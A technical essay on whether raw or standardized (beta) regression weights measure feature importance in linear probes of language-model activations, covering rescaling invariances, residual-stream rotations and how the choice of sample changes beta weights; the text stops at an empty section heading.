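# Standardized regression weights as a measure of feature importance in linear probes

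## Linear probes, activations and beta weights

A linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of a text or an image from the numbers inside a neural network. A researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records its internal numbers, and fits a linear or logistic regression to them. If the regression can tell spam from normal email, the network contains information about spam that can be extracted with a weighted sum. The regression assigns a weight to each number, and many researchers use the sizes of these weights to rank how much different parts of the network matter for the property. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether regression weights can be interpreted this way. A common remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its input, which gives a standardized regression coefficient, or beta weight.

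### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) passes a long vector of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each of its entries is a residual-stream coordinate. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies how a model with 36 layers and 2,560 coordinates at each layer represents immediate and long-term options. An activation is the value of one of these internal numbers on a particular input.

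Each layer contains a feedforward block, or MLP, which expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, passes them through a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. Strictly, a neuron is one of those hidden units, but the literature uses the term more loosely. For example, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, let a "neuron" come from any component of the model.

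A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is why many researchers work with sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that rewrites an activation vector a as a combination of many more numbers z, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild a from them:

z = f(W_enc a + c), â = W_dec z + d

Here f is a nonlinear function, the two matrices W and the offsets c and d are learned, and a training penalty keeps most of z at zero. Each entry of z is called a latent and ideally corresponds to one concept that a person can recognize. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9b with 16,384 latents, of which about 408 are active at a time. Researchers still use neurons as well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues,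 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder latents, and traces a model's computations through the neurons directly.

Here, "feature" means any one input to a probe, whether a neuron, a residual-stream coordinate or a latent.

### Fitting the probe

A probe needs one vector per example, but a text has a vector for every token. Tyagi and Heimersheim try several ways of reducing these to one vector, including taking the average over tokens, the maximum, or the last token. The choice affects the weights because the probe receives only the pooled values, and a feature's maximum over a long email can vary much more than its average.

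With the vectors in hand, the probe computes a score for each example:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

Each x is one feature's activation, and each b is the weight on it. The constant b₀ shifts every score equally and does not affect any ranking.

A linear regression probe chooses the weights that bring the score as close as possible, in squared error, to a numerical outcome. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, fit such probes to the residual streams of 25 models, to predict a word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*) and its grammatical inflection. The best weights have an exact formula:

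W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X holds one row per word and one column per coordinate. Y holds the labels, with a column of zeros and ones for each class, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ sets the strength of an L2 penalty, an extra term in the fitting loss that shrinks all the weights. With λ = 0, the formula is ordinary least squares. An L1 penalty, also common, sets many weights to exactly zero. Both penalties depend on the numerical size of a weight, so their effect on a feature depends on its scale.

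A logistic probe handles yes-or-no properties. It turns the score into a probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and the fitting software searches for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The score is the log-odds of "yes", so a score of 0 means even odds, and each additional point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

An accurate probe of either type shows that the activations encode the property, but not that the model uses this information to produce its output.

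### Raw weights and beta weights

The raw weight b is the feature's coefficient in the score equation when activations are in their original units. It is the change in the score when that activation rises by 1 and all the others stay the same.

The standard deviation s measures how widely a feature's activations spread around their mean in the sample. The beta weight combines the two:

β = b × s

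A feature's beta weight, β, is the change in the score when its activation rises by one standard deviation and the other activations stay fixed. The feature contributes the term b·x to the score, its raw weight times its activation, and the size of β is the standard deviation of that term across the sample. Ranking features by the size of their beta weights therefore ranks them by how much their terms vary from one example to the next.

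For a linear regression, textbooks usually also divide by the standard deviation of the outcome, so that β = b × s / s_y. This expresses the change in the outcome in standard deviations. Dividing by s_y does not change the ranking of features within a probe, because s_y is the same positive number for every feature. Williams (2024) notes in *Standardized Coefficients in Logistic Regression* that standardizing the predictors alone is enough to compare predictors in different units. In a logistic regression, the standard deviation of the log-odds cannot be observed directly, so Williams estimates it from the fitted model. The estimate is still one number for the whole probe, so it does not change the ranking either.

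The argument holds only when there is a single outcome. If a probe has many labels, each can have its own s_y, so dividing by s_y changes how much each label counts when the researcher averages a feature's weights across labels. Comparisons between two probes have a similar problem.

Raw and beta weights can disagree even with only two neurons. Suppose a logistic probe uses both neurons' activations to predict whether a text is in French.

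| | Standard deviation (s) | Raw weight (b) | Beta weight (b × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Neuron B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Neuron B has the larger raw weight (2, against 0.3 for neuron A), but neuron A has the larger beta weight (3, against 1 for neuron B). If the probe gives a text a 50% probability of being French, raising neuron A by one standard deviation, which is 10 units, adds 3 to the log-odds and brings the probability to about 95%. Raising neuron B by one standard deviation, which is half a unit, adds 1 to the log-odds and brings the probability to only about 73%. Neuron B would have to rise by three standard deviations to have the same effect as neuron A.

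The raw comparison instead uses a one-unit change in each neuron's activation. For A, one unit is a tenth of a standard deviation, a common change in the sample. For B, it is two standard deviations. The two rankings differ whenever the ratio of the standard deviations is larger than the ratio of the weights. Here A's standard deviation is 20 times B's, while B's weight is only about 6.7 times A's.

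The same thing happens in ordinary data. Williams regresses body weight on height, age, sex and race for 10,337 people. The two yes-or-no variables have the largest raw coefficients, 3.68 for being Black and −1.54 for being female, compared with 0.75 per centimetre of height and 0.12 per year of age. Multiplying each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation changes the order: height comes first at 7.23 kilograms, then age at 2.13, race at 1.13 and sex at −0.77. Dividing these by the outcome's standard deviation of 15.36 kilograms keeps that order and gives 0.471, 0.139, 0.073 and −0.050.

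A twenty-fold gap in spread between neurons in the same network is plausible, because scales inside networks vary enormously. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, describes how trained transformers reliably develop a few hidden dimensions with magnitudes far above the median. Li and Subramani report activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A large magnitude does not imply a large spread, since a coordinate that was 8,000 on every input would have a standard deviation of zero. But the residual-stream coordinates in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* also have unequal variances, which is the stated reason for standardizing them.

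### How researchers read probe weights today

Some current work treats the size of a probe's weights as a direct measure of feature importance. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to defer to its user, by retraining only the neurons most closely tied to it. They fit a probe to autoencoder latents, translate its weights back into the coordinates of the MLP's input, and keep the largest weights by absolute value until these make up 20% of the total, which leaves about 3% of the neurons. They argue that, because of how matrix multiplication works, "larger weights learned by the probe correspond to more important features".

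A feature's weight alone is not enough to infer its importance. A linear probe sums the products of weights and activations, so each feature's contribution depends on both. A feature with a large weight does almost nothing to separate one example from another if its activation barely varies. Weights can be used to compare importance only if the features have similar spreads or have been standardized first.

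The practice has a longer history in the study of neurons. Fan and colleagues compare six methods of ranking neurons, three of which use a neuron's absolute weight in a linear probe and differ only in whether the penalty is L1, L2 or a mixture of both. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) extends the idea to probes with many labels by averaging a neuron's absolute weights over the labels. In *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of hallucination, Gao, Chen and colleagues similarly select the neurons that have positive weights in a sparse probe.

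*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) calls coefficient size a "natural feature importance measure" and builds a test for false discoveries on it. The test pairs each latent with a knockoff, a synthetic stand-in that mimics the latent's statistical behaviour but carries no extra information about the label. Each latent's score is its absolute weight minus its knockoff's, and the test keeps the latents whose scores pass a common threshold. A latent and its knockoff share a scale, so the subtraction compares weights in the same units. But if the latents are not standardized before they enter the probe, the common threshold compares scores in different units.

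A popular shortcut skips the probe and ranks features by the difference between their mean activations in the two classes. This favours features with a wide spread, whereas raw probe weights tend to favour those with a narrow one. If neurons A and B both separated the classes by exactly one standard deviation, the difference would be 10 for A and 0.5 for B, so A would rank higher only because of its scale. Tyagi and Heimersheim use the shortcut to select latents before fitting a probe, and acknowledge that it may select a high-magnitude latent that discriminates poorly. They keep it because normalizing helped only with selections below 32 latents in an earlier benchmark, and they select 1,024.

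Other researchers do standardize, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with ranking. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) test whether small models that process images and text encode concepts such as the presence of a pedestrian. They observe that most earlier studies trained probes directly on raw activations. For their own probes, they subtract each activation's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples, because variances differ across layers. Those differences could make some probes harder to fit than others and so distort a comparison of layers. They also note that standardizing cannot change whether a straight boundary separates two classes. Because they compare accuracies and never rank neurons, their choice is good evidence of practice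 in the field but little evidence of what a weight means.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) standardizes because a few very large residual-stream dimensions would dominate a raw dot product. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* does so because the L2 penalty acts unevenly on coordinates with different variances.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) is the clearest case of standardizing features to rank them. It looks for latents that distinguish, for instance, civil from uncivil remarks at city council meetings. It standardizes the latents "to ensure features are comparable", keeps between 16 and 256 with the largest difference between classes, fits an L1 logistic probe and ranks the latents by absolute coefficient. Because the inputs are standardized, these coefficients are beta weights, whatever they are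 called. L1 coefficients are biased and shift with the number of features in the probe, so the final ranking uses each latent's median rank over several fits.

Statistical guidance also conflicts on whether standardizing makes coefficients comparable. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, uses a model of wages to show how raw coefficients can mislead. It multiplies each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation and concludes that "we can safely compare them". Williams presents the same calculation but warns that standardized coefficients can be "very misleading", partly because standard deviations differ between groups. The disagreement matters more when researchers act on a ranking, because the latents a probe ranks highly can differ from those that change a model's output, as Guo, Li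 and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*.

A single fit of a probe therefore gives two orderings of its features, one by |b| and one by |b| × s. The two orderings rank neurons A and B in opposite order, although both come from the same fitted equation and have the same predictive accuracy. This leaves open which ordering, if either, measures importance.

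## Whether neurons share a common unit

The usual argument for ranking features by beta weight is that comparing two raw weights only makes sense if one unit of activation means the same thing for both features. If activation units are arbitrary, the argument goes, researchers should compare beta weights instead, because they do not depend on the unit.

Rescaling a feature does not change its beta weight, the product of its raw coefficient b and its standard deviation s. If every activation of the feature is multiplied by a positive number c, the standard deviation becomes c × s, and the probe needs a coefficient of b/c to give the same scores as before. The product is still (b/c) × (c × s) = b × s. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) lists this invariance among the common requirements for a measure of importance, and finds that most measures meet it but the raw coefficient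 does not. For example, the coefficient on a person's height becomes a hundred times larger when height is measured in metres instead of centimetres.

A feature's weight times its mean, its range, or its average distance from the mean is also unaffected by the unit, so invariance alone does not justify choosing beta weights. To prefer beta weights (b × s), a researcher must also assume that one standard deviation of one feature is comparable to one standard deviation of another. Critics of standardizing have mostly disputed this assumption.

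### Apples, oranges and perceptions of doctors

The best-known attack comes from political science. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a regression that predicts how often a person visits the doctor each year:

visits = 10 − 1.5 × apples − 0.25 × oranges + 2 × perception

The apples and oranges variables are the number of each that a person eats per week. The perception variable is the person's rating, from 1 to 10, of how beneficial doctors are.

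Apples and oranges can both be counted in pieces of fruit, and one apple prevents more visits than one orange. They can also be compared by price. If an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar buys two apples, which prevent three visits, or 20 oranges, which prevent five. So even with a common unit, the ranking depends on what the researcher wants to know. Perception has the largest coefficient of the three, but a point on the rating scale can't be converted into fruit or money, so we can't infer anything about relative importance from 2 being larger than 1.5.

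King's hypothetical researcher then tries standardized coefficients. An increase of one standard deviation in apples now goes with 0.9 standard deviations fewer visits, and the same increase in perception goes with 0.5 standard deviations more visits. King replies that standardizing can't create a basis for comparison where there was none, because "standardization does not add information". A standardized coefficient also combines the relationship between two variables with the spread of one of them, so it can change with the sample even when the relationship stays the same.

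King allows exceptions for some psychological scales and attitude measures, where the standard deviation may be the more natural unit, provided the researcher justifies it for each variable separately. Activations resemble these measures in having no everyday unit, but King does not accept this as a general reason to standardize. If the original units mean nothing, King argues, the standardized coefficients are "precisely as meaningless".

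This seems right about activations but too strong about the probe. A probe adds up the terms b·x to get its score, so every term is in log-odds, whatever the units of the activations. (In King's example, every term is a number of visits.) We can therefore meaningfully say that neuron A's term varies three times as much across the sample as neuron B's. But this doesn't make a one-standard-deviation change in A equivalent to a one-standard-deviation change in B, the way a dollar's worth of apples is equivalent to a dollar's worth of oranges. Someone who wants to compare these changes needs a reason to treat them as equivalent, and the standard deviation does not provide one.

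### Three kinds of importance

Part of the disagreement is about the word "importance". The political scientist Christopher Achen separated three meanings of it in a 1982 book on regression, which Grömping summarizes:

- Theoretical importance is how much the outcome changes per unit of the variable. The measure is b, and it requires a natural scale.
- Level importance is how much the variable adds to the average outcome. The measure is b times the variable's mean.
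- Dispersion importance is about how much the variable's spread matters for the spread of the outcome. Achen's measure is the standardized coefficient, which for ranking purposes is b × s.

Achen thought that dispersion importance was rarely of interest, and criticized how often researchers reported it anyway.

The three measures can disagree completely. Take the French-text probe with neurons A and B, give both neurons a mean, and add a neuron C that is large but almost constant:

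| Neuron | Mean | s | b (theoretical) | b × mean (level) | b × s (dispersion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.05 |

Each neuron ranks first on one measure. Neuron C adds about 20 to the log-odds of every text, French or not, and the probe's constant b₀ can cancel this. C therefore barely helps distinguish French texts from others, and ranking neurons by level would be a poor guide to what the probe has learned.

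For a probe that separates two classes, dispersion is much closer to what most researchers want to know. In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), Grömping shows that the variance a regression explains depends on each feature's weight b and standard deviation s only through their product, b × s. When the features are uncorrelated, each one contributes the square of that product, β², so A contributes 9, B contributes 1 and C contributes 0.0025, and A accounts for about 90% of the variance in the probe's score.

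A standardized weight describes a feature's importance to the probe's score in one sample. Researchers who rank features by raw weight seem to want something closer to theoretical importance, which is a property of the feature itself. That requires activations to have a natural scale, and whether they do depends on where in the network the probe gets its inputs.

### Neurons with arbitrary units

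The unit of a neuron's activation is most clearly arbitrary when the neuron uses the ReLU nonlinearity, which passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation exactly ten times larger on every input. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then cancels the change, so the next layer receives the same numbers as before. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that each hidden neuron in a network can be rescaled this way by its own positive factor, so a continuous family of networks with different weights computes the same function.

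Now do this to neuron B. Its standard deviation goes from 0.5 to 5. An unpenalized probe fitted to the new activations gives it a raw weight of 0.2 where it used to have 2, and makes the same predictions as before. Neuron A's raw weight is still 0.3, so A and B have swapped places in the raw ranking, although neither the model's behaviour nor the probe's accuracy has changed. B's beta weight is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as ever. Since every ReLU neuron has its own factor, anyone can produce any ordering of the nonzero raw weights this way. (With a penalty the predictions can change too, because a smaller weight costs less.)

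This is a serious problem for raw weights, and it also arises outside probes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) studies rankings based on gradient size, which measures how quickly a model's loss changes as its parameters change. Kim proves that rescalings of this type can produce any ranking of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In one test, Kim rescaled the heads of a sentiment classifier without changing its predictions, then used the gradient ranking to choose 22 heads to remove from each version. The two lists differed in four heads, but after the removal one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing on a two-way task.

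Researchers can run into such rescalings by accident. Kim points out that quantization tools, which compress a model by storing its numbers with less precision, often first even out the weights of neighbouring layers or move scale from activations into weights. A probe fitted to the compressed model could then have quite different raw weights. But the eight public models Kim tested needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired attention matrices, so released models are not necessarily far out of balance. Because these factors are for attention, we can infer little from them about how uneven MLP neurons are.

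Most recent language models do not use plain ReLU layers. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models have gated layers, in which a neuron's activation is a product of two parts:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

Two separate matrices compute the gate and the up-projection from the same input, and the gate passes through SiLU, a smooth curve that resembles ReLU. Multiplying a neuron's row of the up-projection by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the model unchanged. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that this rescaling fails on the gate because SiLU is curved, so SiLU(10z) is not 10 × SiLU(z). But the free factor in the up-projection is enough to make a probe's raw weight on each neuron arbitrary.

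The factor in a gated layer can be negative, since *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) allows any invertible diagonal matrix. A negative factor flips the sign of both the neuron's activation and the probe's weight. For these neurons, the sign of a weight is therefore arbitrary too, and only the size of the beta weight is fixed.

This has two limits. First, older models often have ungated layers with a smooth nonlinearity such as GELU, where the rescaling is not exact, for the same reason that it fails on the gate. Second, a neuron's unit can affect training even if it doesn't affect what the finished network computes. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling a neuron changes how fast its incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other. The scales of a trained network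 therefore partly reflect its training, and one could argue that a neuron with a wide spread has it for a reason. Even so, a researcher who wants to describe the function that the network computes should not want an answer that can be reversed by rewriting the network without changing that function.

### Units for autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders have the same freedom, but here researchers usually remove it by convention. In the rebuilt activation, each latent multiplies its own decoder vector, a column of W_dec. Doubling a decoder vector and halving its latent gives the same result, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) writes in one line:

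D·z = (cD) × (z/c)

The common solution is to give every decoder vector a length of 1. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) does this after each training step. An L1 penalty on the latents makes some such rule necessary, because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking its latents and lengthening its decoder vectors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also normalizes after training, resetting the decoder vectors to length 1 and rescaling the encoder to compensate, which leaves the output unchanged. A latent's units can therefore depend on whether the code rescales it after training.

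Once the decoder vectors have length 1, latents have a common unit, much as price provides one for fruit in King's example. Raising any latent by 1 moves the rebuilt activation vector by the same distance, and the raw weight is the change in the probe's score per unit of that distance. This is a real basis for comparison, which a researcher can accept or reject depending on the question. However, equal distances in different directions need not affect the model equally. The comparison also works only within one autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that one unit of a latent in two different autoencoders need not be an equal intervention.

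Researchers could treat MLP neurons in the same way, measuring each neuron's activation by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. They would then divide the neuron's raw weight by the length of its outgoing weight vector. In the rescaling above, both shrink tenfold, so the ratio stays the same. Like the beta weight, this ratio doesn't depend on the choice of unit. It measures how strongly the probe responds to a fixed-size change in the activation, measured by that length, whereas the beta weight also depends on how much the neuron varies in the data.

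### Residual-stream coordinates

The coordinates of the residual stream mostly do share a common unit. Most transformers normalize the stream as a single vector before each block. RMSNorm, the common version, divides every coordinate by the vector's length, up to a constant. Because all coordinates have the same divisor, their relative sizes matter.

Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the first coordinate were ten times larger, the vector would be (30, 4), its length would be about 30.3, and dividing would give about (0.99, 0.13). Rescaling only the first coordinate therefore also reduces the second, from 0.8 to about 0.13. Dividing some later weights by 10 cannot undo this, because the length depends on the whole vector and so changes by a different factor on each input.

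Coordinates of the residual stream already share a common unit, and standardizing them removes differences in size that affect the model. The lie-detector and temporal-preference studies standardize them for sensible reasons, but those reasons do not show that the raw units were meaningless.

A probe's inputs share a unit if it reads the residual stream itself, but not if it reads the normalized and scaled copy. After dividing by the length, the normalization usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next block's input weights can absorb these scales, so each coordinate of the scaled copy has a free factor again.

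What is arbitrary in the residual stream is the choice of axes. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate the entire stream of an RMSNorm transformer without changing what it computes. Rotation preserves the length of a vector, so it does not interfere with the normalization:

RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x)

Here Q is the rotation matrix and Qᵀ undoes it. In practice, Q is multiplied into the matrices that write to the stream, and Qᵀ into the matrices that take input from it. LayerNorm, the other common normalization, also subtracts the vector's mean, which singles out one direction, so Ashkboos and colleagues first convert LayerNorm models to the RMSNorm form. To compress a model, they rotate the stream onto its principal components and delete those along which it varies least. This removed up to 25% of Llama-2 70B's parameters while keeping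 99% of its performance on their test tasks.

Beta weights change when the axes are rotated. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and a probe uses only the first, with a raw weight of 1. The beta weights are 3 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation, each new coordinate is an equal mixture of the old ones (up to sign), with a standard deviation of about 2.24. To produce the same scores, the probe needs weights of about 0.71 on both, ignoring signs, so both beta weights have a size of about 1.58. The two coordinates now appear equally important, although the model and the probe's predictions are unchanged.

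Raw weights do no better here, going from 1 and 0 to a tie at 0.71. The freedom to rotate the residual stream without changing the model's function undermines any ranking of individual coordinates based on that function alone. In a trained model, a few coordinates do have much heavier tails than the rest, which suggests that the axes are not random. That would make the axes worth studying as a product of training, but it doesn't show that the coordinates are the natural parts of the computation.

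MLP neurons are safer in this respect. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that changing the residual stream's coordinates by reordering them or flipping their signs leaves the activations inside the MLP identical. The cancellation that Ashkboos and colleagues use gives the same result for general rotations. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so one cannot freely mix the neurons. Their beta weights are therefore stable under rescaling of the neurons and rotation of the stream.

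### Comparing weights across layers

Neurons in different layers may not share a unit, even if neurons within each layer do. The residual-stream vector tends to get longer with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the vector grows whenever the blocks' additions point even partly in its existing direction. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls this growth well known in models that normalize before each block. In such models, the next block depends far more on the vector's direction than on its size, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). A one-unit change is therefore larger relative to the vector early in the network than it is later.

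Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured how activations grow across the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, an open model. Their typical size (root mean square) rose about eightfold, from roughly 0.13 in the early layers to 1.0 in the late ones, and reached 1.66 in the last layer.

Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe at each layer to separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman", and then added random noise to the activations until the probe's accuracy fell below 60%. Late layers tolerated about 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. Reblitz-Richardson then rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size, retrained the probes and repeated the test. The ratio dropped to about 2, so most of the late layers' apparent robustness had come from a difference in units. At 8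 of the 37 training checkpoints, the layers no longer came in the expected order.

Raw probe weights also depend on the scale of the activations, but inversely. If a late layer's activations are eight times larger and encode a property equally well, an unpenalized probe there needs weights only an eighth as large. A researcher who pools features from all layers and ranks them by raw weight will therefore tend to pick early layers just because their activations are smaller. Beta weights remove this difference, as does multiplying every weight in a layer by that layer's root mean square. The second correction has an advantage for residual-stream coordinates because it preserves their relative sizes within the layer.

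Fine-tuning can also shift the unit. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the model on different texts, and the copy trained on blunt moral statements had activations about 10% smaller on average than the other two. Its probes were also the most sensitive to noise. Correcting for scale removed about two-thirds of the gap in sensitivity but did not change the order of the three copies.

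## How the choice of sample changes a beta weight

A neuron's beta weight can change with the data, though not with the neuron's unit of measurement. The standard deviation s is computed from the sample, so b × s combines how strongly the probe responds to a feature with how much that feature happened to vary in the chosen texts. This is the main statistical objection to ranking features by beta weight, and it would apply even if every feature had the same unit.

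King demonstrates the problem with three observations of one predictor and one outcome:

X = (2, 4, 4), y = (5, 5, 6)

The best-fitting line is y = 4.5 + 0.25X. The standard deviations are about 1.155 for X and 0.577 for y, so the standardized coefficient is 0.25 × 1.155 / 0.577 = 0.50. Now add a fourth observation, with X = 20 and y = 9.5. It lies exactly on the line, so the slope stays at 0.25. But the standard deviations rise to 8.39 for X and 2.14 for y, and the standardized coefficient becomes 0.25 × 8.39 / 2.14 = 0.98. Someone who saw only the two standardized coefficients would think the relationship had almost doubled in strength.

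If the weight isn't divided by the outcome's standard deviation, it changes even more, from 0.29 to 2.10. The fully standardized weight changes less because the new point also increases the standard deviation of y. With a single predictor, the fully standardized weight equals the correlation between X and y, so it can't exceed 1.

A sample that doubled the spread of every feature would leave the ranking of the beta weights unchanged. The ranking changes only if some spreads grow or shrink more than others. Williams (2015) compares two such populations in *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization*. In both, three variables predict a fourth, with raw coefficients of 30, 2 and 1. The only basic quantity that differs is the standard deviation of the first variable, which is 1 in the first population and 2 in the second.

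| Predictor | Raw coefficient (both) | Standardized, population 1 | Standardized, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 30 | 0.090 | 0.167 |
| X2 | 2 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
| X3 | 1 | 0.284 | 0.301 |

X1 moves from third place to second. The coefficients of X2 and X3 also change, because X1 partly determines both variables and so makes them vary more. Early activations in a neural network similarly feed into later ones, so a set of prompts that makes one early feature vary more could change the beta weights of many later features.

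Collecting more data from each of two populations does not make their beta weights agree if the feature's spread differs between them. *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients*, a guide from the University of Virginia Library, simulates two populations in which the outcome rises by 2 for each unit of x, but x has a standard deviation of 5 in one and 9 in the other. The slope times the standard deviation of x (b × s) settles around 10 in the first population and 18 in the second. Going from 25 observations to 250 only makes each estimate more precise.

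### The dispute in epidemiology

Epidemiologists argued about this in the 1980s and early 1990s. They usually want to know how an exposure changes a person's risk, and the answer should not depend on who enrolled in the study. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations as measures of effect*, rejected both statistics for this purpose.

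Newman and Browner (1991), in *In Defense of Standardized Regression Coefficients*, took the other side. One advantage they point to is that standardized coefficients do not depend on the units of the predictors, which makes risk factors easier to compare. Greenland, Maclure, Schlesselman, Poole and Morgenstern replied in the same issue of *Epidemiology* with *Standardized Regression Coefficients: A Further Critique and Review of Some Alternatives*. (The reply is on pages 387 to 392. Some online references link instead to page 393, which is a separate comment, Criqui's *On the use of standardized regression coefficients* (1991).)

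The reply discusses two studies of cholesterol and heart disease, which a University of Virginia Library guide uses as its main real example. The Pooling Project's analysis included only people who were 40 to 59 at the start, while most participants in the Honolulu Heart Study were 60 to 75. If cholesterol is related to age, its standard deviation will probably differ between the two groups. Standardizing the coefficients then makes the two studies harder to compare, even though both measure cholesterol in the same unit. The guide quotes a regression textbook by Fox and Weisberg, which likens standardizing to using an "elastic ruler".

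The critics are clearly right about comparisons between studies. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* (1976) had already advised against using standardized coefficients to compare causal relationships across populations. The case for standardized coefficients is stronger when they are used to rank several predictors within one study.

### When spread is part of the answer

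Newman and Browner's point about units matters for neurons, because rescaling a ReLU network can put the raw weights in almost any order. But a better argument for beta weights is that some questions are partly about how much a feature varies.

Kellogg School of Management's *(The Significance Levels of the) t-Ratios vs. Beta-Weights*, a teaching note, imagines that a hot tub adds $5,000 to the value of a house in both Winnetka, Illinois, and Palo Alto, California. Fewer than one in a hundred homes in Winnetka has a hot tub, compared with about half in Palo Alto. For a yes-or-no variable, the standard deviation is

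s = √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of cases with a "yes". This gives 0.5 for Palo Alto and less than 0.1 for Winnetka, so b × s is $2,500 in Palo Alto and under $500 in Winnetka.

An assessor valuing a single house needs the $5,000 figure for a hot tub, but someone who wants to know why prices vary within each town needs something closer to the beta weight. In Palo Alto, where lots and living space don't differ much, hot tubs would be one of the main explanations. In Winnetka, lot size, living space and distance from the lake would all rank above hot tubs. Each ranking is correct for its own town, but neither shows how important hot tubs are in general.

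Most sparse-autoencoder latents are inactive on most texts. Suppose two latents have the same raw weight and the same activation whenever they are on, but one fires in half of the texts and the other in 1%. The first has about five times the beta weight of the second. This ranking is right for identifying which latents account for the differences in the probe's scores on this dataset, but it is a poor way to find a rare latent that determines the probe's output whenever it fires.

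### Prompts and class balance

The fourth observation in King's example is there by chance, but in a probing experiment the researcher chooses the texts and so strongly influences every standard deviation.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the residual-stream vector's length in seven language models. At the last token of the prompt, three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it ranged from 5.2% on biomedical questions to 13.2% on news articles. In Gemma-2-9B-it, it ranged from 17.5% on biomedical questions to 88.1% on scientific papers. The length of the whole vector is not a feature in a probe, so we can't use these figures to determine how much any ranking would change. But they make it unlikely that a coordinate's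 standard deviation will be the same on different corpora.

The balance between classes matters too, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a feature has the same variance w² within each class, the two class means differ by D, and a share p of the examples is in the positive class. Then

s² = w² + p(1 − p)D²

With w = 1 and D = 4, a balanced dataset gives s = √5, or about 2.24. If only 5% of the examples are positive, s drops to about 1.33, although the feature's distribution within each class is unchanged. A feature with the same mean in both classes has s = 1 in both datasets. Making positives rarer therefore lowers the beta weights of features that separate the classes, but not those of features with the same mean in both.

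Raw weights are more stable than standardized ones when the sample changes. If a logistic probe's equation is correct and there is no penalty, sampling more examples from one class changes the constant b₀ but not the raw weights, apart from sampling error. Williams similarly notes that oversampling a minority group in a survey biases the standardized coefficients of a correctly specified model but not the raw ones. Real probes rarely meet these conditions exactly, so their raw weights will also change a little.

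The choice of sample matters for probes that monitor a deployed model. Researchers often train such a probe on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, but harmful texts may be very rare in deployment. Ranking features by their beta weights in the training set describes their importance in that balanced mixture, which may never occur in deployment.

### Token positions

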